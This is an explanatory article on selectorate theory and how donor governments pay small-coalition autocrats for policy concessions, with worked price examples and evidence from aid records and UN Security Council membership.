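# Paying autocratic rulers to join and keep international agreements

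## What are side payments and small-coalition rulers?

A side payment is a transfer of money or other benefits that makes an agreement worthwhile for a party that would otherwise stay out or cheat. Governments use such payments to win the cooperation of other governments, many of them autocracies. Selectorate theory offers an explanation of why autocrats might readily accept them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory from the late 1990s and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). On their account, a ruler who stays in office with the help of a few people needs to compensate only those few for an unpopular policy. The theory is relevant to AI because an international agreement on AI safety would probably need the consent of some governments that answer to very small groups.

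A 2025 agreement between the United States and Eswatini, an absolute monarchy of 1.2 million people in southern Africa, is a clear example of an aid-for-policy deal, in which a government gives money or other resources in exchange for a policy it wants from a foreign government. On 14 May 2025 the two governments signed a memorandum under which Eswatini agreed to take in up to 160 people from other countries whom the United States was deporting. In exchange, according to Amnesty International, the United States would give Eswatini 5.1 million dollars "to build its border and migration management capacity". Two sources told Reuters that King Mswati III agreed as soon as he heard the proposal, according to a Reuters report carried by the South African news site Polity (2026). The United States was already Eswatini's largest single foreign donor. In November 2025 the finance minister confirmed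 that the money had arrived and said that it had gone into the national disaster agency's account, Africanews (2025) reported. At the time, human rights lawyers were arguing in court that the deal was unconstitutional. None of this reporting shows that the money reached the king's own supporters or establishes why he agreed.

### Selectorate and winning coalition

Selectorate theory classifies political systems by the sizes of two groups rather than by labels such as "democracy" and "dictatorship". Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate (S) as the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader, for example through a vote, a military rank or a party card. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A small-coalition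 ruler is one whose winning coalition is a small group, such as officers, party leaders or relatives.

The size of one group does not determine the size of the other, so the theory can distinguish regimes that a single scale from autocratic to democratic would treat as the same.

| System | Selectorate | Winning coalition | Coalition as a share of the selectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Large: the electorate | Large: the voters it takes to win under the electoral rules | High, often around half |
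| One-party state | Large: party members, or all adults where the party stages elections | Small: the top of the party and the security forces | Very low |
| Monarchy | Small: the royal family and nobility | Small: the court | Higher than in a one-party state |
| Military regime | Small: officers of sufficient rank | Small: the junta and key commanders | Higher than in a one-party state |

The model simplifies real systems. For instance, it gives every member of the selectorate equal weight, although one general may command more troops than ten others.

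### Private and public goods

In the model, a leader has a fixed budget. He can spend it on private goods (contracts, posts, cash), which only chosen supporters receive, or on public goods (security, clean air), which reach everyone. He keeps whatever he does not spend.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors explain the choice with an example. A leader has a budget of 1,000 dollars, and spending all of it on a public good would give every person in the country a benefit worth 20 dollars. If he needs 10 supporters, he can instead give each of them 100 dollars, which they will prefer. If he needs 100, the same budget gives each of them only 10 dollars, and they would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

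In the full model, the leader buys both private and public goods, because each extra unit of either is worth a little less to the person receiving it. Giving every supporter one more dollar still costs the leader as many dollars as he has supporters, while one more unit of a public good costs the same however many supporters he has. So as the coalition grows, private goods become more expensive relative to public ones, and the leader shifts his spending toward public goods.

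Most policies mix benefits for everyone with rewards for some. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give an example from the political scientist Robert Bates's work on agricultural policy in Africa. State marketing boards there bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, which hurt every farmer. The same governments then handed out cheap loans, fertilizer, seed and irrigation, and could choose which farmers got them. These subsidies rewarded some farmers, whereas a higher crop price would have benefited them all.

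The exception is a system where the leader needs support from more than about half of the selectorate. He can survive there by holding a minority large enough to block any rival, so a higher threshold shrinks the group he has to please. The authors think such systems are rare.

### The loyalty effect

Coalition size settles what kind of reward supporters get. How much they can demand depends on how easily someone else could take their place.

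A rival who wants to unseat the ruler has to win over some of the ruler's supporters. He can promise to spend the entire budget on them, but he cannot credibly promise to keep them in his coalition once he takes office. By then he will learn whom he can trust and rebuild the coalition around those people. In the model, a defector's chance of being among them is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. The sitting ruler has already done this sorting, so his current supporters can count on staying.

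A cash-only version of the model, with invented figures, illustrates the effect. A ruler has 1,000 dollars a year and needs ten supporters, who value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. A supporter who defects to a rival gets 100 dollars immediately, a tenth of the budget. Once secure, the rival pays his coalition no more than the old ruler did.

- If the selectorate has 20 members, the defector has an even chance of keeping his place under the new ruler. The old ruler must pay each supporter about 18 dollars a year to hold him.
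- If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the chance falls to one in a hundred, and about 10 dollars a year is enough.

The ruler's total yearly spending is m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S), where R is the budget and δ is the weight that supporters put on next year's income, set here at 0.9. The original condition also covers public goods and personal ties between leader and supporter. It implies, surprisingly, that patient supporters get less than impatient ones, because the ruler's advantage lies in what he can promise for later years.

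A supporter in a one-party state will therefore tolerate much that he dislikes, because he would probably lose everything he gets from the regime if he left. Courtiers and junta members can expect more for their loyalty because they come from a smaller pool, even though their rulers also depend on few people.

Loyalty of this kind lasts only as long as supporters expect the ruler to last. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, give the example of Robert Mugabe, who kept the support of the army and the elite through 37 years in power despite ruining Zimbabwe's economy. They turned on him when his health failed and they feared that his wife would succeed him. New rulers are also vulnerable, because their supporters do not yet know who will keep a place. The model treats supporters as interchangeable, but a general whose troops are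 loyal to him personally may not be. Any new ruler would want to include him, so his odds of getting a place are better than W/S, and the present ruler has to treat him accordingly.

### How researchers measure coalition size

Nobody can count the members of a winning coalition from outside, so researchers infer its size from institutions. The index in *The Logic of Political Survival* draws mainly on Polity, a dataset of regime characteristics that has nothing to do with the news site. A country gets one point for each of four conditions:

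- the regime is not military;
- the chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election;
- recruitment to that office is open;
- there is a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives a score between 0 and 1. The measure of the selectorate is a score for how the country chooses its legislature.

The index has only five values, although the theory treats coalition size as a continuous quantity. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) found that in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 observations, the winning coalition is measured as larger than the selectorate it is supposed to be part of.

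Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, raised a more damaging objection. The index is built from the same components as standard democracy scores, so an apparent effect of coalition size may really be an effect of democracy. To separate the two, the book controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S do not explain. Clarke and Stone proved that this procedure attributes everything the two have in common to coalition size, which biases its estimated effect exactly as if democracy had been left out of the analysis. When they controlled for democracy itself, most of the book's main findings disappeared. For government spending, the coefficient on coalition size went from 2.32 to −4.47, which would mean that larger coalitions go with lower spending. Their remedy has a drawback, since holding a democracy score fixed leaves little independent variation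 in an index made from the same components. Even so, the early statistical results are weak evidence that coalition size itself produces these effects, although this objection does not undermine the logic of the model.

Bormann and his co-authors proposed counting ethnic groups instead. Their selectorate is the share of the population outside groups that suffer political discrimination, and their winning coalition is the share belonging to groups with representatives in the executive. Both measures are actual population shares, and the coalition can never exceed the selectorate. But the method works only where politics is organised along ethnic lines, and it counts a ruler's whole ethnic group as part of his coalition even if he depends on only a dozen colonels from it.

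The theory's own authors have since replaced their index. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a measure from V-Dem, a project that surveys country experts about political institutions and covers nearly all countries since 1789. It has four components:

- how independent the body that runs elections is;
- how independent opposition parties are;
- how high the barriers to forming or joining a party are;
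- how far succession is closed, whether by heredity, within the military or within a single party.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the components on a common scale, average them and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. The new measure takes thousands of distinct values. In their tests, it generally accounted for 30 measures of government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type did, including when they compared non-democracies only with each other.

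The new score is a real improvement, but it still measures how open access to the coalition is, not how many people are in it. A ruler who depends on nine people and one who depends on three hundred could receive similar scores if both ban opposition parties. The succession component also takes the highest of its three scores, so it does not distinguish a closed monarchy from a closed party state. A foreign government can use the measure to see which regimes are more closed than others, but it will learn little about how many people a ruler must compensate.

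Other researchers have studied which groups support a regime. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) sorts the social groups that supported each regime between 1789 and 2020 into 14 categories, and finds that support coalitions have broadened over time, especially in autocracies. In related work, reviewed in a V-Dem policy brief, the same team argues that a coalition's diversity matters for a regime's survival, as well as the coalition's size. An index of size alone does not measure diversity, which may matter to a payer because a coalition of army officers will not want all the same things in return for a concession as a coalition of officers, clergy and business owners.

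### Side payments, participation and compliance

Side payments can take forms other than cash. Rwanda would receive roughly $7.5 million in American support for accepting up to 250 deportees, under a written agreement seen by Human Rights Watch (2025). That is about $30,000 per place, close to the roughly $32,000 in Eswatini's deal. Ghana seems to have had visa restrictions reversed in return for signing a similar agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and some observers suspect that lower tariffs helped persuade Eswatini and Uganda. Zimbabwe refused to take deportees and had its travel visas suspended. That was a penalty rather than a payment, though the two can be hard to tell apart when a government imposes a restriction and then offers to lift it.

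A side payment can aim to secure participation, which is joining an agreement, or compliance, which is doing what the agreement requires afterwards. Eswatini participated by signing. To comply, it must accept people as they arrive and continue to do so while lawyers challenge the arrangement in court. By May 2026, a year after the signing, Polity put the number of people detained under the deal at 19. This does not show that Eswatini failed to comply, because 160 was a maximum and the number of arrivals also depends on how many people the United States sends.

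Eswatini had confirmed receiving the full $5.1 million half a year earlier, so the United States could no longer withhold any of it if the king changed his mind. So far, that comes to about $268,000 for each person detained. A fee for each person accepted would have tied the money to compliance, but it would also have given Eswatini less reason to sign.

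## Why would a small-coalition ruler sell a policy more cheaply?

A policy concession is a policy change that a foreign government wants but that leaves the ruler's own side worse off. Two formal models of foreign aid build on the idea that the ruler needs to compensate only his essential supporters for it. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2007) examines how a leader's winning coalition and selectorate affect the aid-for-policy deals he makes. *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) focuses on coalition size, government revenue, and how easily a leader can compensate his supporters for a concession.

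### The two leaders and their bargain

The leader of a potential donor country bargains with the leader of a potential recipient. Both want to stay in office, and each has a coalition to satisfy. *Lit in review* (2010), an economics blog post about the 2009 article, notes that the leaders differ only in the size of their coalitions and the money available to them. Neither cares about the poor in the recipient country.

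One assumption in the model is that the concession is a public good in the donor country, where everyone benefits from it, and a public bad in the recipient country, where everyone is worse off. *Institutions and Foreign Aid* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, gives three examples of what donors buy: Egypt's security cooperation with Israel, permission to fly over a country during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and lower trade barriers.

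A deal could proceed as follows:

1. The donor's leader offers a sum of money for the concession, or offers nothing.
2. The recipient's leader accepts or refuses.
3. Each leader announces who will be in his coalition and what public and private goods he will provide. A challenger in each country announces a rival coalition, which has to include at least one of the leader's supporters, and a rival set of goods.
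4. The members of the selectorate choose between leader and challenger. If even one member of the leader's coalition defects to the challenger, the leader loses office.
5. The winner carries out his policies.

The domestic contest in this sequence comes from a companion article, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008), which also includes a revolutionary who tries to overthrow the whole system. The offer and the reply are a reconstruction, because the abstracts of the 2007 and 2009 articles describe the trade and its results but not the order in which the leaders make their offers.

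Sherman (2012), summarizing the authors' later book in *Bad Behavior, Good Politics, and Ideas*, explains that a deal depends on the least the recipient's leader needs to keep his coalition happy despite the concession and the most the donor is willing to pay. Any price between the two leaves both leaders better off, but if the donor's maximum is lower than the recipient's minimum, no deal is possible.

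Aid is especially useful to a ruler because he does not have to tax anyone to get it. In the 2008 article, public goods make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore has a reason to provide some public goods even if his supporters would prefer cash. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith classify aid, along with oil and mineral income, as "free resources", which reach the government whether or not the population is productive. The ruler can pass all of the aid to his supporters or keep it.

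### A worked price

The following example shows how the recipient's minimum price depends on his supporters. It is a simplification and not the authors' model.

Suppose that a ruler gives each of his supporters 20,000 dollars a year. Their utility, the measure of how well off they are, is the natural logarithm of that income. This means that a given percentage increase is worth the same to everybody, while an extra 100 dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. The concession reduces each supporter's utility by 0.1, which is about as bad for them as losing 9.5% of their income. The ruler must add a sum x that restores their original utility:

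ln(20,000 + x) − 0.1 = ln(20,000)

Solving for x gives 20,000 × (e^0.1 − 1), or about 2,103 dollars for each supporter. The lowest price the ruler can accept is that amount times the number of supporters. In the table, the donor values the concession at 10 million dollars.

| Supporters | Yearly reward for each | Compensation for each | Lowest price | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $2,103 | $2.1 million | Yes |
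| 4,000 | $20,000 | $2,103 | $8.4 million | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | $2,103 | $2.1 billion | No |
| 1,000 | $2 million | $210,342 | $210 million | No |

If the donor pays the lowest price each ruler will accept, it buys from the first two and pays the second four times as much. The ruler with a million supporters is too expensive because so many people need compensation. The last ruler in the table has only 1,000 supporters, but they are so rich that 2,103 dollars would mean almost nothing to them. With 1,000 supporters, a deal is possible only if each receives less than about 95,000 dollars a year.

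These prices cover one year. If the concession continues, the supporters keep losing from it, and the ruler has to keep compensating them.

### Who receives aid, and who receives the most

In 2007 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith made two sets of predictions that look contradictory. They predicted that a country is more likely to receive aid if it has few resources, a small coalition and a large selectorate, and if the concession is not too politically damaging. But among the countries that do receive aid, they predicted that the amount rises with the size of the coalition, the country's resources and the issue's salience (its political importance), and falls as the selectorate grows. Their 2009 predictions are the same for coalition size, wealth and salience.

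The two sets are consistent because a higher minimum price for the ruler makes a deal less likely and makes any deal that still happens more expensive.

The example can show both effects if the donor wants many different concessions, whose value to it is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 10 million dollars. The ruler with 1,000 supporters charges 2.1 million, so the donor buys 79% of the concessions he could offer. The ruler with 4,000 supporters charges 8.4 million, so the donor buys only 16%. The first ruler therefore receives aid about five times as often, while the second receives four times as much each time. Average aid, with refusals counted as zeros, mixes the two effects and comes to about 1.7 million dollars per concession for the smaller coalition and 1.3 million for the larger.

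The ruler's price also rises with the country's wealth. If each of the 1,000 supporters received 40,000 dollars instead of 20,000, the price would double. In this theory, supporters in a richer country can expect more because a challenger has a larger budget to win them over, and the ruler has to match the challenger's offer.

When an issue is more salient, a concession can hurt the ruler's supporters more and also be worth more to the donor. Suppose each supporter loses 0.2 from the concession instead of 0.1. The ruler with 1,000 supporters now needs 4.4 million dollars, and the ruler with 4,000 needs 17.7 million. A donor that values the concession at 10 million will buy only from the first. If the donor also values the concession more, and would pay up to 20 million, it will buy from both and pay each about twice as much as before.

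Egypt's peace with Israel is a standard example of a valuable concession. *Foreign Aid* (thirdwave, 2015), a web page that reproduces parts of a paper by Bueno de Mesquita, attributes Egypt's large aid receipts to that peace. Most African countries have less valuable concessions to offer and receive less aid. A country's bargaining position can also change for a while, for example when it wins a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) describes such a seat as an opportunity to trade policy support for aid.

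The donor may also be able to choose among sellers. If both rulers in the example could supply the same concession, the donor would buy it from the one with 1,000 supporters. According to the slides in *Institutions and Foreign Aid*, a donor will pay a democracy only if no autocracy can provide something similar. Aid to democracies should therefore be rare but large. Egypt could charge a great deal partly because no other country could make peace with Israel on its behalf.

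### Why a larger coalition is harder to compensate

With logarithmic utility and a fixed amount of spending, the number of supporters makes no difference to the price. Compensating 4,000 supporters costs more than compensating 1,000 in the example because each supporter receives 20,000 dollars in both cases, so the ruler with the larger coalition spends four times as much overall. If both rulers had 20 million dollars to spend, the 4,000 supporters would receive only 5,000 dollars each. Each would then need 526 dollars in compensation, for a total of 2.1 million dollars, the same as for the 1,000 supporters.

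The result depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use square roots instead of logarithms, so that value declines more slowly. With square roots, if both rulers spend the same total and the loss is set so that the ruler with 1,000 supporters still needs $2.1 million, the ruler with 4,000 supporters needs about $4.3 million. A ruler who needs more supporters from the same selectorate usually also has to spend more in total, because each supporter has a better chance of keeping a place in a rival's coalition. That higher spending raises the price under either assumption.

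Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argued in 2009 that leaders with larger coalitions also find it harder to compensate supporters for a concession, because they rely more on public goods. A leader who depends on millions has to compensate them by building more clinics or improving security for everyone, including people whose support he does not need. He already provides many public goods, so providing a little more adds little to anyone's satisfaction.

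The functions in the 2008 article make it possible to estimate how much this matters. If W is the number of supporters and p is the price of one unit of public goods, then g units of public goods and z units of private goods for each supporter cost pg + Wz. Each supporter's satisfaction is √g + √z. A leader who divides total spending M in the best way between the two can make up for a small loss c at a cost of approximately

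2c√(M / (1/p + 1/W))

This price rises with W but levels off. Suppose a unit of public goods costs as much as giving a unit of private goods to each of 100,000 people, and every leader spends the same total. A leader with 1,000 supporters spends 99% of the money on private goods, and a leader with a million supporters spends 9%. The price is roughly twice as high with 4,000 supporters as with 1,000, and about ten times as high with a million. In the worked example, which has no public goods, the price with a million supporters is a thousand times the price with 1,000.

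Compensating supporters with public goods is therefore less efficient than handing cash to a few officers, but far cheaper than handing cash to a million voters. This means the 2.1 billion dollars in the table is much too high an estimate of what a democracy would charge. The theory's claim that small-coalition rulers are cheaper still holds, but the size of the discount depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured directly.

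### How a large selectorate lowers the price

The loyalty effect, under which supporters accept less when a rival could easily replace them, also lowers the price of a concession. In the earlier cash-only example, a rival could offer each of the ruler's ten supporters 100 dollars immediately. The ruler could keep them loyal for about 18.2 dollars a year each if the selectorate had 20 members, and for about 10.1 dollars if it had 1,000. Now suppose the ruler makes a concession that costs each supporter the equivalent of 10 dollars a year. A rival promises to cancel it, but everybody expects the rival to restore it once he is secure, because he will want the aid too.

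Defecting is now worth 110 dollars in the first year instead of 100. To prevent defection, the ruler must raise each supporter's yearly pay to 20.0 dollars if the selectorate is small and 11.1 dollars if it is large. The increase is about 1.80 dollars with a small selectorate and 1 dollar with a large one, so the large selectorate cuts the price of the concession by almost half.

Neither increase covers the 10 dollars each supporter loses. The supporters stay anyway because the rival would soon impose the same loss on them and might also drop them from his coalition.

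This advantage depends on what the ruler's supporters expect the rival to do. If they believed that he would reject the concession permanently, each of them would need the full 10 dollars, and the size of the selectorate would not matter. A nationalist rival who had built his reputation on opposing the concession could therefore make it much more expensive. Uncertainty about the present ruler would also weaken his position. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), a paper on uncertainty among the elite, what a leader must offer depends on how unsure his supporters are of their places under him compared with under a challenger. If he purges his coalition often, they have less reason to think that staying with him is safer than defecting.

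An autocratic party leader should be able to sell the same policy for less than a king whose coalition is the same size and equally well paid at the start, because the party leader's selectorate is much larger.

### Why the buyers are rich countries with large coalitions

The same reasoning explains who pays for concessions. The donor's leader could have spent the money at home, so he has to compare what his supporters gain from the concession with what they would have gained from that spending.

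In *The Dictator's Handbook* (Carnegie Council, 2011), the transcript of a talk by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith about their book of the same name, Smith estimates that a candidate needs about 35 million votes to win the US presidency. If a president divided 10 million dollars among those voters, each would get 29 cents. He would do better to spend the money on any foreign concession that each of them values at more than 29 cents. If a dictator with 1,000 essential supporters divided the same sum among them, each would get 10,000 dollars. Few changes in another country's policy would be worth that much to a supporter such as a general, unless they affected his own safety or income.

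Wealth adds to this difference because a rich government has more to spend and each dollar matters less to its supporters. In 2007 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also predicted that donors tend to have a relatively small selectorate. This fits the loyalty effect, since a leader with a small selectorate has to work harder to please his supporters.

These predictions describe tendencies. Oil-exporting autocracies also give aid, and the slides in *Institutions and Foreign Aid* mention aid from members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, to poor Muslim countries. A small-coalition ruler may be willing to pay for a concession that benefits his own supporters, such as one that keeps a friendly government in power next door. He has less reason to pay for one that mainly benefits his population.

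At the Carnegie Council, Bueno de Mesquita asked his audience who favoured promoting democracy around the world, and then who thought the United States should give aid to Hamas, which had won an election. Only a few supported the aid. He concluded that people prefer a foreign government that does what they want to one that is democratic. The audience's answers are not evidence about voters in general, since a person can support democracy and still refuse to fund an armed group. But they illustrate his claim that democratic leaders who pay dictators are often serving their own voters.

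### Who gains and who loses

In 2009 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, in their model, aid benefits both leaders and harms the recipient's citizens but not the donor's. The donor's leader gets a policy that his supporters value more than the money. The recipient's leader gains if he is paid more than the minimum he would accept. With 1,000 supporters at 20,000 dollars each, he needs 2.1 million to leave them no worse off. If he negotiates a payment of 5 million, he has 2.9 million left to keep or to spend on securing his position.

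How much each leader gains depends on what the other knows. In *Playing Hard to Get*, Luongo (2024) models a recipient that can misrepresent its policy preferences before the donor makes an offer. If misrepresenting them is easy enough, recipients that already agree with the donor sometimes pretend to disagree and receive aid for it. In the worked example, a ruler whose supporters do not object to a policy could claim that they would each lose 0.1 and collect 2.1 million dollars for a policy he would have adopted for free.

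A leader can also lose by taking part. Malis and Smith (2021) studied a different exchange, in which one leader makes a concession in return for a public show of support from another, such as a visit. They found that the opportunity for such exchanges can force leaders to accept deals that leave them worse off than diplomatic isolation would. Smith is also an author of the model in which both leaders gain from aid, but that finding should not be extended to every kind of payment.

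The recipient's citizens lose in two ways, according to the extracts on thirdwave. They have to live with a policy they dislike, and the payment helps the ruler who sold it stay in power. In 2007 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggested that this explains why many people in poor countries "hate the United States and want to live there". On their account, American aid buys unwelcome policies from those people's rulers, while the American government has to provide public goods at home.

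The losses can be much larger than the gains. Suppose the country in the example has 10 million citizens outside the coalition, each with an income of 1,000 dollars, and they dislike the concession as much as the supporters do. Compensating each of them would take about 105 dollars, or roughly 1.05 billion dollars in total. The donor values the concession at 10 million dollars, so there would be no deal if the ruler had to compensate everyone, and it happens only because he can ignore almost all of the people it hurts.

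This conclusion assumes that the concession is bad for everyone in the recipient country, and *Lit in review* is somewhat sceptical of that assumption. In the extracts on thirdwave, Bueno de Mesquita defends it by arguing that a donor would not need to pay for a policy that the recipient's people already wanted. But under his own theory, a small-coalition ruler has little reason to adopt a policy because it is popular, and he may reject one that would help most citizens if it would hurt his supporters. For example, a donor might have to pay him to close a polluting factory that belongs to a general. The people living near the factory would then gain from the concession itself, even if the money also helped the ruler to stay in office.

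That kind of concession can also reverse the theory's prediction about price. A small coalition makes a ruler cheap to buy when a concession hurts the whole population, but it can make him very expensive when the harm falls on the few people who keep him in power. Suppose a policy hurts the ruler's 1,000 supporters far more than anyone else and lowers each supporter's utility by 1 unit instead of 0.1. Each would need about 34,400 dollars in compensation, so the ruler would refuse anything below 34.4 million. An elected leader who depends on a million voters might agree to the same policy for much less, because the people it hurts would be a tiny part of his coalition and he could stay in power without them.

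## Does the record of foreign aid fit the theory?

There is fairly strong evidence that governments trade aid for policy, but much weaker evidence that rulers with small coalitions sell their policies for less. The evidence on price is weaker partly because researchers can see only which countries received aid, how much and when, and not the lowest price a ruler would have accepted.

### Aid from rich countries, 1960–2001

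Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested their 2009 model on aid that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, gave directly to other governments between 1960 and 2001. As they predicted, relatively poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid, but among recipients the amount rose with coalition size, wealth and salience. They also concluded that OECD members had little humanitarian motive for giving aid.

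Some of these results could appear even if the theory were wrong. A charitable donor would also favour poor countries. A donor that wanted to reward democracy would also give more to countries with large coalitions. Researchers can hardly distinguish that motive from the one the theory proposes, because measures of coalition size overlap heavily with democracy scores.

Other results are harder to explain by charity or a wish to reward democracy. Richer recipients got more aid than poorer ones, which charity does not explain. Countries with small coalitions were more likely to receive aid but received less of it, whereas a donor rewarding democracy would favour large-coalition countries in both respects. This difference between who received aid and how much they received is the best support for the theory in the OECD data.

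### Who becomes a donor?

The theory also predicts that donors will have large coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledged in the same article that this was hard to test, because almost all the donors in their data had the highest possible score for coalition size. Data on OECD members also leave out most autocratic donors. China has given aid since the 1950s, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates began in the 1960s and 1970s.

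Fuchs and Müller (2018), in *Democracy and Aid Donorship*, built a dataset to fill this gap. They sent a questionnaire to the governments of 175 countries, asking when each had first given aid, and added information from scholarly articles and the internet. The dataset covers 114 countries, 88 of which had given aid. Half of those donors were low- or middle-income countries. Morocco, for example, has had an aid agency since 1986, and Mongolia set one up in 2013.

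Whatever makes a country democratic might also make it more willing to give aid, so simply comparing democracies with autocracies could mislead. Fuchs and Müller therefore predicted each country's level of democracy from that of neighbours with a similar political history. Democracy tends to spread through regions in waves, and they argue that these waves are unlikely to affect a country's decision to give aid except by changing its own level of democracy.

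Fuchs and Müller found that democracy makes a country, if anything, slightly less likely to become a donor. Income matters more in democracies than in autocracies, and poor democracies are especially unlikely to start giving aid. Fuchs and Müller suggest that voters in a poor country see aid as charity they cannot afford, while an autocrat can ignore such objections and collect the benefits.

This contradicts the prediction that large coalitions produce donors, although the importance of income in democracies fits the prediction that donors are wealthy. Fuchs and Müller attribute the mismatch to the assumption that a concession benefits everyone in the donor country. Aid can also win business for a few companies, and a ruler with a small coalition has good reason to pay for that if his supporters own the companies.

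The dataset records when a country began giving aid, but not how much it gave or what it received in return, so a small training programme counts as much as one worth billions. The finding is also only about donors. It suggests that other autocracies may bid for the same concessions, but it does not affect the claim that small-coalition rulers are willing to sell them.

### Temporary seats on the Security Council

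Countries that receive a lot of aid differ from other countries in many ways, so it is hard to tell what the donor is paying for. The United Nations Security Council offers a better test. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise military action, so a vote on it is valuable. Five of its 15 members are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms and cannot stand for immediate re-election. A government that wins one of these ten seats gains a vote suddenly and loses it on a date known in advance.

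Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, studied American economic and military aid to developing countries between 1946 and 2001. They compared each country's aid while it was on the Council with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. On average, a country received 59% more American aid while it was a member.

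Vote buying is not the only possible explanation. Membership might draw attention to a country's needs, or a country whose international standing is rising might win both a seat and more aid. But in either case, aid should stay high after the term ends. Kuziemko and Werker's estimates, converted here into percentages, show that most of the increase disappears:

| Year | American aid compared with the country's usual level |
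|---|---|
| Year before election | 4% lower |
| Year of election | 52% higher |
| First year on the Council | 55% higher |
| Second year on the Council | 104% higher |
| First year after the term | 22% higher |
| Second year after the term | 16% higher |

Only the increases in the year of election and the second year on the Council are statistically significant. The General Assembly votes only about three months before a term begins, but countries often announce their candidacy long before the vote, which gives a donor time to prepare to raise aid in the election year.

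Kuziemko and Werker also checked whether aid rose more when votes mattered more. They counted the *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Security Council each year and used the counts to divide the years into three groups. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the years with the least coverage and nearly 170% more in the years with the most. A country begins campaigning for a seat years in advance and cannot know whether its term will coincide with a crisis, so rising international standing is unlikely to explain this difference.

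Aid from UN agencies followed a similar pattern, rising by 53% in the busiest years. Most of the increase came from the children's agency UNICEF, whose contribution rose by 63%. The United States has no formal control over UNICEF, but every executive director since 1947 had been American. Aid from the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency, where American influence was weaker, showed no clear pattern.

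The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. The 59% estimate has a 95% confidence interval that runs from about zero to more than 150%. It also depends on how the analysis treats countries that received nothing. Kuziemko and Werker used the logarithm of aid, and because zero has no logarithm, they entered one dollar for those countries. A first payment of 13,000 dollars then counts as a far larger increase than a doubling from 10 million to 20 million. When they excluded years in which a country received no aid, the increase in the busiest years was only about 40%, and aid in the quietest years was about 41% lower than usual, which vote buying would not explain.

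Kuziemko and Werker estimate that a seat brings a country an average of $16 million a year in additional American aid, and $45 million in the busiest years. These figures match their percentage estimates applied to average aid of about $26 million per country. A few very large recipients raise that average, so most members probably gained less.

Much of the increase came from governments that had previously received nothing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013) report that about 18% of developing countries outside the Council received no American aid in a given year, compared with about 9% of newly elected and serving members. This fits their distinction between the chance of a deal and its price, because a seat gives a government something worth buying even if the donor previously had no interest in its policies.

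None of this shows that the money changed any votes. Nobody knows how a member would have voted without the aid, and governments rarely put a resolution to a vote if they expect to lose. For example, the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote. There is some evidence that members were punished, however, since the United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused in 1990 to support the use of force against Iraq.

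There is even less evidence on whether autocracies sold their votes more readily. Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006), a blog post about a talk by Werker, mentions that autocracies received bigger increases than democracies when they joined the Council, although democracies received more American aid on average. The post suggests that autocrats can sell votes more easily because they have no domestic constituencies to worry about. Kuziemko and Werker's published article does not include this comparison. Even if the comparison is right, it does not show that each autocrat charged less, because autocracies could have larger average increases if more of them made a deal, as in the earlier example in which the cheaper ruler received aid about five times as often.

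### Slower growth in elected autocracies

Aid that buys a vote may also harm the country that receives it. *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2010) found that countries elected to the Council had slower economic growth, became less democratic and restricted the press more than comparable countries.

In the working paper behind that article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured growth in income per person over the four years after a country's election, which cover its term and the next two years. Incomes grew by 5.2% in elected countries and by 8.7% over similar periods elsewhere.

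They then compared each elected country with the four countries most similar to it in population, income and level of democracy. The effect differed sharply between democracies and other regimes:

| Change over four years, compared with similar countries | Democracies | Non-democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 0.7 percentage points higher | 5.0 percentage points lower |
| Democracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.021 higher | 0.055 lower |
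| Press restrictions, from 0 to 100 | 0.2 points lower | 5.75 points higher |

The changes are statistically significant only in non-democracies. Other statistical methods gave a similar pattern, but the estimated loss of growth in a fully autocratic country ranged from about 4 to 7 percentage points.

Selectorate theory's explanation is that an autocrat who depends on taxes faces a dilemma, because a free press and freedom of assembly help people work productively but also help them organise against him. Aid allows him to restrict these freedoms and still pay his supporters, even as the economy suffers. A democratic leader needs too many supporters to stay in power this way.

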